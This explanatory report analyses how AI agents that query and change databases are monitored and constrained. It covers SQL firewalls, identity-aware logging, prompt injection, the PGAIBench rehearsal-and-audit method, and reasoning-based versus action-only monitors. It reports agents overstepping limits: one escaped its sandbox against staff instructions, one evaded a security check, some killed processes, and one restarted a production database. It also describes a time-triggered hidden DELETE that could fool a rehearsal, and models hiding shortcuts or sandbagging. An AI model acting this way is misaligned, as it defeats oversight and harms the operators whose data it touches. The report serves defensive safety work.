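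Oracle's marketing page *Data Safe Features* says of this approach that "There are no false positives". Oracle's documentation contradicts this in the usual sense of the term, since it says that a violation may be an attack or just a statement the authorised user hasn't run before. Security analysts call the second kind a benign trigger.

### How much agents' queries vary

In an FAQ, Oracle (2024) recommends the approved list of SQL statements for applications with a well-defined set of queries. For administrators and others who write their own SQL, Oracle says that statement policies are "usually not appropriate" and that only the connection rules fit. The FAQ is about people, but the same limit applies to an agent that composes SQL for each request.

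*Supporting Our AI Overlords* reports on 44 runs in which OpenAI's o3 model answered questions that required data from two databases. The model sent an average of 12.67 queries per run and used about 55% of them to explore tables or columns rather than to attempt an answer. Hints about where to find the data reduced the average only to 10.38.

Newer models behave similarly. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents on 104 questions, and each averaged 9 to 10 database queries per question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 38.5 queries on its hardest question. Exploration ranged from 22% of tool calls for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 51% for GPT-5.5. The database may have received more statements than these counts suggest, because GPT-5.5 often put its exploration, queries and calculations into a single Python program. At ten queries per question, 100,000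 questions a day would produce the million daily queries assumed in the earlier false-alarm calculation.

Customer data from the database company MotherDuck show the same shift. Its *Agents Don't Query Like Humans Do* reports that agents ran 29 times as many queries as people in the latest month, up from 6 and 16 times in the two months before. The ratio is probably too high, because it counts human queries only if they were written in MotherDuck's own interface. Agent queries were also smaller, scanning a median of 7,000 rows compared with 200,000 for people. An alarm for unusually large reads, a standard way to catch a human thief, could therefore miss an agent that copies a table in small pieces. The median gap between an agent's queries was four seconds, so an agent could run about 75 more queries while an analyst spent five minutes on one alarm.

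For a firewall, the number of different statement structures matters more than the number of queries. In *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, a model attempted each question 50 times, and often fewer than 10–20% of the steps in the resulting query plans were distinct. This overlap is a good reason for a database to reuse its work, but it is little evidence of how long an approved list would be, because two queries can share nearly every step and still need separate entries.

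*RelAgent* (2026) found no duplicates among 264 queries that an agent wrote for 32 prediction programs. But each program was for a different task, so there was little reason to expect duplicates.

*Reliable Answers for Recurring Questions* (2026), which proposes reusing SQL that an administrator has already checked, gives the most useful figures, taken from a real workload. It groups queries that differ only in their values, much as SQL Firewall does. About 30% of the queries had a structure that appeared only once, and about 22% had one that appeared exactly twice. All of the first group and half of the second had a new structure when they arrived, so at least 41% of the queries did. The paper estimates that more than half of the queries would match an earlier one, which puts the share with a new structure below 50%.

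A firewall that started with an empty list and approved every structure after its first appearance would thus have flagged between 41% and 50% of these queries. The rate should fall as the list grows, but perhaps slowly. *Are LLMs Overkill for Databases?* (2026) generated over 20,000 questions with matching SQL for 376 database designs and found a few very common structures and many rare ones. A short capture period would collect the common structures but miss many of the rare ones, which would keep setting off alarms for a long time.

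Exploration could make this better or worse. *Supporting Dynamic Agentic Workloads* (2025) argues that each of an agent's small test queries touches new columns or tables, but offers no measurements. MotherDuck observed that queries in quick succession often read the same data. Test queries also tend to be simple, such as reading the first ten rows of a table. An administrator of a database with 20 tables could approve one such query per table in advance, but this would be impractical at OpenAI, whose data platform has 70,000 datasets.

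### Narrow agents and open-ended analysts

An approved list can work well for an agent that doesn't write its own SQL. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the model chooses from fixed actions, which may be SQL templates with blanks for the values. The shop's agent could have one template for a customer's orders, another for delivery dates and a third for returns.

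The approved list then needs only a few dozen entries, and a violation would usually mean that a developer has changed a template or that someone is using the agent's login in another way. Both are worth investigating. The agent could still loop through every customer number, so the company also needs to limit how many customers it can look up per hour or check that each customer has an open request.

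An analyst agent can't work from a few dozen query templates. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an analyst agent that answers employees' open-ended questions. If an intermediate result looks wrong, such as when a query returns no rows, the agent investigates and tries another query. The developers found that very prescriptive instructions made its results worse.

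Even there, employees often repeated the same analyses, so OpenAI turned routine ones such as weekly business reports into reusable workflows. These workflows are still instructions to a model, which may write different SQL each week. A company that wanted to use a firewall could save the SQL itself for such reports and run it from a separate account with an approved list. Open-ended questions would go through another account with only connection rules.

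### Whose name appears in the log

SQL Firewall applies a separate policy to each database account, so it is less useful when agents share an account. If ten agents use one service account, each can run any SQL statement allowed for any of the ten, and the log doesn't show which agent or person was responsible for a query.

Microsoft's *Audit Frontier AI Agents with SQL MCP Server* (2026) compares three ways for the server to log in. In two of them, the audit log does not identify the person who made the request. With a username and password, the log records the account in the server's settings. With a managed identity, which removes the need for a password, it records the application.

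The third way, called On-Behalf-Of, works in four steps:

1. The user signs in through Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, and receives a token, a temporary digital credential.
2. The agent forwards the token to the SQL MCP Server.
3. The server exchanges it for a token that the database accepts, and connects as that user.
4. The database applies the user's permissions and records the user's name with each statement.

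The log also has a field for the intermediate application's identifier. The server rejects any configuration that combines On-Behalf-Of with cached responses, because a shared cache could return one user's data to another.

Forwarding the user's token is a large improvement on a shared account, but the log then attributes the agent's choices to the user. If an employee asks for a sales report and the agent deletes a table while preparing it, the log records the deletion under the employee's name. The application identifier shows that the statement came through the server, but it may not show which of several agents sent it. An agent that runs overnight without a signed-in user has no user token to forward, so it needs its own identity.

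Under On-Behalf-Of, the monitor combines a person's queries with those of the person's agents in one profile of normal behaviour, unless it separates them by application.

A better record would name both the agent and the person. Datadog, a monitoring company, does this for some agents on its own platform, according to its *Track Agentic Usage in Your Organization*. The record has separate fields for the agent, the user who authorised it and whether it was working interactively or autonomously. Coverage of Datadog's own agents is incomplete, and agents that customers or other companies build look the same as any other use of an access key or service account.

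Investigators can't reliably fill this gap by looking for agent-like behaviour. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) found that two behavioural rules tested on a Windows computer also flagged every ordinary program that did the same things as an agent. The test used only 12 synthetic agents, but the same problem is likely in databases, where a scheduled script can send queries as fast as an agent.

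### Limiting rows and columns by person

Recording the user's name is useful after an incident. Oracle's Deep Data Security also uses the user's identity when a query runs, to decide what data it may return. In Oracle's example, Emma may see only her own HR record. Her manager, Marvin, may also see the records of the people who report to him, except for their home addresses and social security numbers. An agent working for either of them gets only the data that person may see.

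The application presents two tokens, one for the person and one for its own access to the database. According to Oracle's *End-User Security Context*, the database checks that the tokens, which typically last about an hour, are meant for it and haven't expired. It then ties the session to the person's identity and roles, and every statement runs within the limits they set. On Oracle's blog, Akkus describes the rules behind these limits as grants that specify which rows, columns and operations each role may use.

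Oracle demonstrates the effect with one query that two people cause an agent to run:

```
SELECT employee_id, first_name, ssn, salary, ...
FROM hr.employees ORDER BY employee_id;
```

When Alex, a manager, and Indira, an employee, query the database through a shared service account, both receive everyone's salary and social security number. With Deep Data Security on, the same SQL returns different data to each of them. SQL Firewall could not make this distinction because it compares the structure of SQL statements, which is identical in both cases.

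Filtering can make an agent's answers misleading. If Marvin asks for the company's average salary, the agent may write a correct query but receive the average for only Marvin and his team, because the database filters out everyone else's rows. The agent could then report that figure as the company average unless it accounts for the filtering.

The protection is also weakest for the people with the most access. An agent working for the head of payroll can read every salary because the head of payroll is allowed to.

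### Permissions against detection

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make a strong case for restricting agents instead of detecting misuse. Their concern is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, such as a comment field in a customer's record. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while both the agents and their defences rely on current kinds of language model. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action.

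Restricting permissions protects against repeated attacks better than detection does. If a detector stops 99% of attacks and an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the agent's account has no permission to delete anything, all 100 attempts to delete data fail, however they are worded. Unlike the learned profiles, a missing permission also creates no queue of uncertain alarms.

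For an agent that answers questions from a database, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that the model write the SQL and the analysis program before any data comes back. Ordinary software then runs both, and the model never reads the rows. An instruction hidden in a customer's comment therefore can't influence the model.

With this design, however, the agent can't examine a result and decide what to do next. OpenAI's agent depends on this feedback, and a large share of the queries in the two research tests were exploratory. The design also doesn't stop a user who directly asks for something harmful, and a sandboxed program can still reveal data through its analysis, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge.

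Tight permissions also have drawbacks. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) follows Claude Code through eight incidents in a company's message-sending system. The agent could write diagnostic queries for the production database, but a person had to run them. By the time the result came back, the lock causing the trouble might already have gone.

In all five incidents that depended on several processes running at once, the agent lacked access to information it needed, and its first diagnosis was wrong. In one, measurements refuted six of its hypotheses before the team found that changing one setting would fix the problem. The agent's reasoning also contributed to four of the five failures.

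Pinto directed the agent as part of his job and had no comparison group, so the study can't show how much faster an agent with more access would have been. About 79% of the model calls went to a DeepSeek model that the company preferred for its cost, and a stronger model might have needed less information. But the agent mostly lacked access to live diagnostic data. A company could let an agent read the current locks without letting it change anything, and Pinto proposes a restricted interface for this.

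The main objection to relying on permissions is that an agent can misuse access it legitimately has. The shop's agent needs permission to read customers' orders, and it can use that permission to copy them all. A hidden instruction could make Marvin's agent send his team's salaries to someone else. Hospitals have the same problem with staff who snoop in patient records.

Permissions are still the better starting point, partly because they make the remaining monitoring easier. If a customer-service agent can open only one account at a time and normally opens 20 an hour, counting its queries will reveal an attempt to copy 50,000. Counting queries wouldn't help with an analyst agent that is allowed to read the whole table, because it could copy every account in one query.

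### What the vendors have measured

Vendors have published little about how well these products work with agents. The figures in Oracle's FAQ for SQL Firewall concern speed. In an internal test with 140,000 statements a second, capturing them added 1% to the processor time per transaction, and enforcement added no more than 1.5% even when every statement was a violation. These are good results for a tool that checks each statement before it runs, but they don't show how many violations an agent would cause or how many would be harmful.

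Oracle says it doesn't expect violation logs to be "voluminous" in a well-trained environment. The measurements of query structures suggest this is realistic for fixed templates but optimistic for an analyst agent. A company could check this by running the firewall in logging mode on one agent's account for a month.

Oracle's evidence for Deep Data Security is a demonstration and favourable quotations from industry analysts. Oracle later announced an extension of the product to more data locations and relationships between tables, again without customer results. Microsoft's sample application displays the name by which the database identifies the user. This shows that the user's identity reaches the database, but not how much it helps investigators in practice.

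OpenAI has deployed a data agent on an internal platform with more than 3,500 users. Access is strictly pass-through, so employees can use the agent to query only the tables they may already read. If an employee lacks access to a table, the agent reports this or looks for another dataset the employee may use. Xu and colleagues describe regularly comparing the agent's SQL and results with correct ones, but they give no figures for refused queries, misuse or security alarms. Pinto's study, also from a live system, measures how access affected its agent's diagnoses, but not whether a monitor would have caught a harmful query.

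## PGAIBench: reviewing database changes before they run

An agent can take a company's website offline with a statement that is within its permissions and on the approved list. Whether a change is safe often depends on what the database is doing at that moment, which the text of the statement doesn't show. PostgresAI's *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026), published on 23 November, tests how well current models handle this problem and proposes a way to check each change on a copy of the database first.

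PGAIBench gives the model a live PostgreSQL system that other programs keep querying while the model works. The system has a primary server, which accepts changes, and a standby server, which continuously copies them and can answer read-only queries. Most tests of coding agents instead apply the agent's change in an isolated container and run pass-or-fail checks.

### How a valid change can stop a website

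Suppose a shop's agent wants to make sure that no order lacks an e-mail address. It sends a valid statement at an unlucky time.

| Time | Who | Statement | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Finance | A SELECT on `orders` for a ten-minute report | Runs |
| 9:01 | Agent | `ALTER TABLE orders ALTER COLUMN email SET NOT NULL;` | Waits for the report |
| From 9:01 | Customers | `SELECT status FROM orders WHERE id = 4127;` and similar lookups | Wait behind the agent's change |
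| 9:10 | Finance | The report ends | The change runs, then the lookups |

The delay comes from locks, which stop statements from interfering with each other. According to PostgreSQL's manual, the lock for an ordinary SELECT conflicts only with an ACCESS EXCLUSIVE lock. The agent's change needs an ACCESS EXCLUSIVE lock, so it has to wait for the report to finish. The customers' lookups could run alongside the report, but PostgreSQL makes them queue behind the waiting change.

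*Schema changes and the Postgres lock queue* (Farries, 2024) shows that new writes get stuck in the same way, so the whole table is effectively unavailable. The blockage can also spread to other tables. If the shop gets 50 lookups a second and its database accepts 100 connections, the waiting lookups will use up every connection in about two seconds.

PostgreSQL holds a transaction's locks until the transaction ends, so a session can cause the same queue even after its report has finished running. Samokhvalov (2021), in *Zero-downtime Postgres schema migrations need this*, produces the queue with a session that reads a one-row table and then sits idle with its transaction open. An agent could easily cause the same problem by opening a transaction, reading a table and then spending two minutes on its next step.

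The usual remedy is to stop waiting for the lock after a short time and try again. Samokhvalov, who founded PostgresAI, sets the limit at 50 milliseconds, and in his example the change succeeds on the 12th attempt. The pauses between attempts matter because if the agent retried immediately, lookups that normally take 0.1 milliseconds could take nearly 50 on average.

A limit on how long a statement waits for a lock doesn't make every change safe. The Build's *All Your GUCs in a Row* gives the example of a column type change that gets its lock in under a millisecond and then holds it for an hour while PostgreSQL rewrites the table. The limit has no effect there because the statement is no longer waiting.

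PostgresAI describes other harms that depend on the state of the system. For instance, raising one setting on the primary before raising it on the standby can stop the standby from applying changes until somebody restarts it. Dropping a table takes milliseconds on a 128-row test copy, but the table in one of the benchmark's scenarios holds 5.1 tebibytes, and dropping it can stall the standby.

When asked, leading models can list the standard precautions, such as a limit on lock waits. PGAIBench tests whether they also examine the system they are about to change.

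### Thirteen harms

Acting alone, the models caused 13 measured harms. PostgresAI later replayed 391 of the models' changes, including these 13, so about 3% of the changes did measurable damage. That isn't an estimate of the rate of harm in ordinary work, because PostgresAI built the benchmark around situations where valid SQL goes wrong.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 tied for the top score, but in all five attempts at one task it crossed an unstated limit against restarting the database. A restart disconnects everyone using the database. Three of the attempts broke the live primary. The other two stopped at a rehearsal, but only because the result exceeded a threshold the model had set itself.

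The model failed all five attempts, which suggests a habit rather than an occasional slip. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate on this task is about 48% to 100%. This was only one task, and nobody had told the model not to restart. I think the test is still fair, since an experienced engineer would ask before restarting a busy production database. Companies can avoid relying on an agent's judgement here by not giving it permission to restart databases.

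Agents also had trouble repairing databases in a separate test, *DIAGDBENCH* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which gave them 454 faulty PostgreSQL and MySQL databases to diagnose and fix. The best agent, which used GPT-6 Astra, scored 56.24, and most scored below 45. The scores are low partly because the researchers deliberately kept difficult cases. Part of the score compares the database's performance after the repair with its normal performance, so an agent that caused a short outage during the repair might lose nothing on that part. PGAIBench is more useful for judging harm to people using the database during the change.

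### Proposing, rehearsing and approving

PostgresAI's proposed safeguard, AAA, divides the work between two models and an ordinary program:

1. The Analyst, a model that can't write to the production database, investigates the problem and drafts a change request.
2. The Actor, a program with fixed rules, runs each step on a two-server copy of the system and records the effects.
3. The Auditor, a separate model, reads the request and the measurements. It can approve the change, reject it or send it back for more work.
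4. The Actor applies the approved steps to production.

In PGAIBench, a second model decides whether to go ahead with a change after it has been tried on a copy. Replit's publishing process also tries changes on a copy but leaves that decision to the user. PostgresAI says it aims for one engineer to oversee 1,000 database clusters, and that engineer couldn't read every request.

The Actor can stop some changes without consulting the Auditor. In the tests, the rehearsal automatically caught broken queries, lock stalls, and standbys that had stopped copying changes. These checks don't use a language model, so they incur no model fees and a persuasive change request can't influence them.

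They did miss some harms. xAI's Grok 4.7 dropped several indexes, the lookup structures that let a database find rows without reading a whole table. The indexes looked unused because PostgreSQL counts their use separately on each server, and no query on the primary had needed them. Queries on the standby did need them, and the standby became very slow. A check that covered only the primary found nothing wrong. A fairly simple remedy in this case is to add up the counts from every server and run typical queries on the standby during the rehearsal.

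### When the copy misleads the reviewer

Z.ai's GLM-5.3, acting as a reviewer, approved a dangerous change of the same type as the one in the shop example. The rehearsal had finished quickly, but it ran on a small table. PostgreSQL normally has to check every existing row before it can forbid empty values in a column, and it blocks other queries on the table during the check. At a million rows a second, the check would take a hundredth of a second on a copy with 10,000 rows and over half an hour on a production table with two billion.

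The copy also needs realistic traffic. On an idle copy, the shop agent's change would go through at once, because no report would be holding a lock. Even after a realistic rehearsal, someone could still start a long report between the approval and the real change, so the Actor should keep a short limit on lock waits when it applies the change to production.

Claude Haiku 5.5 made the opposite mistake as a reviewer, blocking almost everything because it overreacted to noise in the measurements. Response times on a busy system vary from second to second, so a harmless change can easily coincide with a slow spell. Running the same traffic several times without the change would show the reviewer how much variation is normal.

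For most of the reviewing models, measurements from the copy cleared up false alarms. This is promising for the method because the language-model guards in the query-auditing tests lacked these measurements and often refused harmless requests. But the results for GLM-5.3 and Claude Haiku 5.5 show that a company can't assume a capable model will work well as the Auditor, so it has to test the model it plans to use on both harmful and harmless changes.

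The Auditor's task is small. It reads one change request and one set of measurements, and an engineer can check a sample of its decisions by hand. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes a much larger audit, in which the evaluation group METR investigated OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. METR spent roughly $400,000 using AI to read them and still had doubts about whether the AI's account was accurate.

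Making enough copies may be harder. *Branchable Databases Aren't Ready for Agentic Workloads* (2026), from the DAPLab research group at Columbia University, reports tests of several systems that copy databases quickly. The systems soon reached a limit on active copies, used a lot of resources to make copies, or had slower reads. DAPLab expects agents to need dozens to thousands of copies at once. Slower reads are a particular problem for rehearsals because they could make a harmless change look harmful.

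### Twelve out of thirteen

PostgresAI replayed the models' changes through AAA to estimate how much harm it would have prevented. The rehearsal and the Auditor together blocked 12 of the 13 harmful changes and approved 377 of the other 378. The approval count matters too, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have blocked all 13 harmful changes.

Twelve out of 13 is 92%, but because the sample is so small, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 99.8%. The results are compatible with a system that misses one harmful change in three.

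Even that interval is probably too narrow. The calculation treats the 13 harms as independent, but three of them appear to be Claude Fable 5.2 making the same mistake in the same task. If AAA can catch that mistake once, it will probably catch it all three times, so the sample contains fewer than 13 separate tests.

A larger problem is that PostgresAI ran the replay on cases it had already studied, which it acknowledges by calling the result "retrospective and in-sample". Safeguards usually do better on failures their designers know about than on new ones. The confidence interval covers only random variation, so it doesn't account for this advantage.

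PostgresAI describes the other 378 changes as "safe or unclassified", so it hasn't established that every approved change was harmless. If any of the approved but unclassified changes would have caused harm, AAA missed more than one harmful change.

Taken at face value, one wrong block in 378 is a false positive rate of 0.26%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01% to 1.5%. That would be far too high for a monitor that judges a million queries a day, but companies change their databases much less often than they query them. Suppose one engineer oversees 1,000 clusters, each with one proposed change a day, and one of those 1,000 changes is harmful. AAA would wrongly block two or three changes a day, or about 15 at the top of the interval, and the engineer could review either number.

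Missed harmful changes are more worrying. At a detection rate of 92%, about 28 would get through in a year, and at 64%, about 130 would. Any of them could cause an outage, so the company would still need backups and a quick way to undo a change.

PostgresAI also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells a service that runs proposed changes, including those from coding agents, on a copy of the customer's data. But it published several failures of its own method, which makes the report more credible. It is also more cautious with its customers than AAA would be, since it promises never to change a production database without the customer's approval.

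A better test would have outsiders write new tasks after PostgresAI had finalized its rules and chosen an Auditor. Models would then attempt each task with and without AAA. This would also show how the Analyst responds when the Auditor sends a request back, which the replay leaves out. The Analyst might correct the mistake or only rewrite the request until the Auditor accepts it.

### What a rehearsal adds to the log

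Unlike an audit log, a rehearsal measures a statement's effects before the change reaches production, such as which queries it delays and whether the standby keeps up. These measurements, like the log's entries, come from outside the model. In the Supabase case, where a command to compare two schemas wiped the database, a rehearsal would have wiped the copy instead, provided the agent had no way around the Actor, such as a stray token like the one the PocketOS agent found.

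Rehearsals are too slow for most queries, because copying the database, running realistic traffic on the copy and waiting for a review could take minutes. It would make sense for a company to rehearse only changes to settings, table structures and large amounts of data, and leave ordinary reads to other controls.

PGAIBench's published harms all concern whether the database keeps working, and don't include an agent reading or leaking data it shouldn't. A rehearsal would be a poor way to detect this, because a query that reads every customer's address may lock nothing important, finish quickly and leave the database unchanged. If the rehearsal copy contains real customer data, an agent that can't read production may be able to read the same records there. The company therefore needs to monitor and restrict access to the copy as well.

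The replay also doesn't test an agent that tries to hide what a change will do. Such an agent could add a small program to the database containing a condition like this:

```
IF current_date >= '2027-03-01' THEN
  DELETE FROM orders;
END IF;
```

A rehearsal in December would delete no orders, so the test would pass. The Auditor could still notice the condition by reading the code, but an agent could disguise the condition or make the deletion depend on something that differs between the copy and production, such as the server's name. PostgresAI's 13 harms came from models that were trying to do their tasks, so they can't be used to estimate how often a reviewer would catch such a trick.

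## Monitors that see only actions, and monitors that also read the model's reasoning

An agent's written reasoning might reveal why it added a suspicious program to a database or opened a particular customer's record. The database log records the statement but not the reason for it. AI laboratories have compared monitors that read a model's reasoning with monitors that see only its actions. Which kind works better depends a good deal on what the monitor has to find out.

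### OpenAI's 24 test environments

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) provides a broad comparison, using 13 evaluations that span 24 environments. ("Chain of thought" usually means a model's written reasoning.) In each test, a second model monitors the first and tries to work out some fact about its behaviour.

In the intervention tests, researchers change something in the task, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether the change influenced the answer. The process tests use problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that needs certain theorems, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In the outcome tests, the monitor has to predict a result that researchers can check independently, for instance whether a program cheated its tests.

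The score, called g-mean², combines the detection rate *d* with the false positive rate *f*:

g-mean² = *d*(1 − *f*).

A monitor that flags everything scores zero, and so does one that flags nothing. Random guessing scores at most 0.25.

The intervention tests need an adjustment because a model may give the hinted answer even without the hint. Suppose it answers "B" in 20% of attempts without the hint and 80% with it. The hint then accounts for about three-quarters of the "B" answers in the second group (0.6/0.8), and a good monitor shouldn't attribute the rest to it. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the score uses this ratio, which chance can distort. With 30 attempts in each group, a hint that has no effect will often appear to have a small one.

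This had already misled OpenAI once. Late in one training run, the model had almost stopped sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). The monitors' score was then mostly measuring chance errors, so they seemed to get worse at detecting sandbagging. Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the attempts to choose which problems to include and calculate the score from the rest.

OpenAI reports that monitoring only actions and final outputs "far underperforms" monitoring the reasoning, which was substantially more useful in almost every setting. One exception was a test of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing too readily with the user, where even the reasoning revealed little. Monitors of one model, o4-mini, also improved faster with more computing time when they could read its reasoning.

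The models in that study are more than a year old. Guan and colleagues published results for the newer GPT-5.4, but only for monitors that read its reasoning, so those results don't update the comparison with monitors that see only actions.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found the same gap in models that repeat the same internal calculations several times before producing each piece of text. Action-only monitors scored much lower than monitors that read the reasoning or the whole exchange. In several examples from a small model called Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, the final answer got shorter as the number of loops rose, and it stopped mentioning a cue that the researchers had planted in the prompt. The prompt had asked for a brief explanation, and the reasoning still mentioned the cue. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations and don't treat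 them as evidence of deliberate concealment.

These tests put action-only monitors at a greater disadvantage than much database work would. OpenAI points out that its intervention tests examine why a model's behaviour changed, rather than whether the behaviour occurred. If a model answers "B", a monitor can't tell from the letter whether a hint influenced the answer. But a DROP TABLE statement on a production database does the same damage whatever the agent's reason for sending it, and a monitor can recognise the danger from the statement. OpenAI's result is more relevant to queries that are harmful only because of their purpose.

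### A monitor that ignores the agent's explanations

Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the monitor in its coding agent, Claude Code. In "auto mode", a second model approves or blocks the agent's riskier actions before they run. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The engineers removed the agent's own messages because an agent could talk the monitor into a bad decision, for example by claiming to own what it is about to delete. They also removed the results of tool calls, which might contain an attacker's instructions.

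When Anthropic also gave the monitor the agent's messages and the tool results, the monitor got worse at catching overeager actions, which go beyond what the user would approve. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and contains less of the agent's framing. Because the test added both kinds of text at once, it doesn't show how much of the decline the agent's messages caused.

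A version of the monitor that read only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly asked for. It most resembles a database monitor, which records actions but not the user's requests. The result suggests that a company should add the user's request to its database log before considering whether to add the model's reasoning.

The finished monitor first runs a quick filter that errs on the side of blocking, then a slower check that reasons about whatever the filter flagged. Anthropic tested both stages on tool calls from its employees' sessions and on synthetic attempts to steal data.

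| Stage | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real) | Overeager actions missed (52 real) | Thefts missed (1,000 synthetic) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

These figures show a weakness in using g-mean² to evaluate monitors for rare harms. The score gives equal weight to detection and false alarms, but a company with very few harmful actions cares far more about a small change in the false positive rate. On the real actions, the quick filter alone would score 0.85 and the full monitor 0.83. Yet with a million actions a day, the filter would block about 85,000 harmless ones and the full monitor about 4,000.

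The 17% figure is rough because it is based on only 52 overeager actions, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the monitor treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A database monitor would have to make the same judgement if a user asked an agent to "tidy up the customer table" and the agent deleted 3,000 inactive accounts.

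False alarms are less disruptive here than in a security operations centre. In auto mode, the agent receives the refusal with a reason and usually finds another way to do the task. A person gets involved only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. A database proxy could return refusals in the same way. But a persistent agent may also find another way to do something the monitor correctly blocked, so the monitor has to count refusals across the session.

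Asking a person to approve every action probably works less well than automated monitoring. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary approval requests. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, but Claude Code's real users approve 97% of requests.

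### When the reasoning stops being informative

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that a reasoning monitor depends on the model writing down any reasoning a harmful action requires, in a form the monitor can read. This condition fails if the model writes illegibly, uses a code or reasons internally. It also doesn't cover harmful actions that require no reasoning. Stealing a database over several weeks probably requires some, but an agent can write a DELETE without a WHERE clause with hardly any thought.

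Training can accidentally make a model's reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

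A monitor that only counted shortcuts in the reasoning would have recorded a large improvement. A check on the model's actions would not have had this problem, provided it could recognise the shortcuts the model took. Google gives the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

OpenAI also graded some models' reasoning by accident, including that of GPT-5.4 mini. It found "no clear reductions" in how well monitors could use the reasoning, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI still expects that enough training pressure of this kind would make reasoning less useful to monitors. The two accidents suggest that the damage varies between training runs, so a company can't infer from one model's good results that the next model's reasoning will be equally informative.

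Deliberate concealment may be harder for a model. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treats the struggle as reassuring, since a model that can't easily choose what to write in its reasoning would have trouble keeping a plan out of it. Google's accident differs because the pressure came from training, so the model didn't have to decide to hide anything.

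A database log doesn't lose information in this way, but a better-trained or more secretive agent might make the log harder to interpret by choosing less obvious statements.

### How laboratories watch their own agents

AI labs use these monitors on agents that work for their own staff. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited use, the model did things that OpenAI hadn't anticipated in its tests, and the company paused access.

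In one case, staff had told the model to post its results on a machine-learning benchmark only to the company's Slack. The benchmark's own instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public site, and the model got around its sandbox to follow them. A GitHub submission looks normal for this benchmark, so a monitor would need to know what the staff had asked for to recognize the problem. In another case, the model evaded a security check through steps that each looked acceptable, but it wrote in its reasoning that it was trying to evade the check.

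OpenAI therefore added a monitor that reviews a session as a whole. It can pause the agent and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions. OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity.

One of those misses was a command that would have killed every process the agent had permission to kill on its machine, but it timed out before it ran. Low-severity seems too low a rating, since only luck prevented damage. A company reviewing database logs should similarly treat a failed attempt to delete a production table as seriously as a successful one.

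OpenAI restored limited access and, several weeks later, had observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards. It doesn't report a detection or false positive rate for the replay, and a replayed agent doesn't always repeat what it did the first time.

Anthropic uses auto mode for all its internal work with Claude Code. Its monitor stopped an agent from killing processes across roughly 2,000 computing units and making deletions that would have destroyed running training jobs. Anthropic has also logged earlier incidents in which agents attempted migrations on a production database.

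Anthropic examined external users' sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. It looked for actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that were at least as harmful as deleting rows from a production database. It found them in 2.4% of flagged auto-mode sessions and 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval. The lower rate in auto mode is encouraging but weak evidence, because users chose their mode and may have used each for different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often agents cause such harm in general.

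About 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto contain at least one blocked action. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the monitor is useful, but false alarms alone could produce a similar figure. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.996²⁶). Without knowing how many of the blocked actions were harmful, we can't tell how much of Gusto's 10% reflects useful blocks.

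The evaluation group METR has been more critical of Anthropic's monitoring. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree with the company that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was probably low. They attribute this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and call the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

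Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. The reviewers' view of the monitoring matters because they had seen evidence that outsiders had not.

Even a good monitor is useless on a system it isn't connected to. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi lists an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources as one of the report's topics. An unmonitored copy of a production database would be a similar gap.

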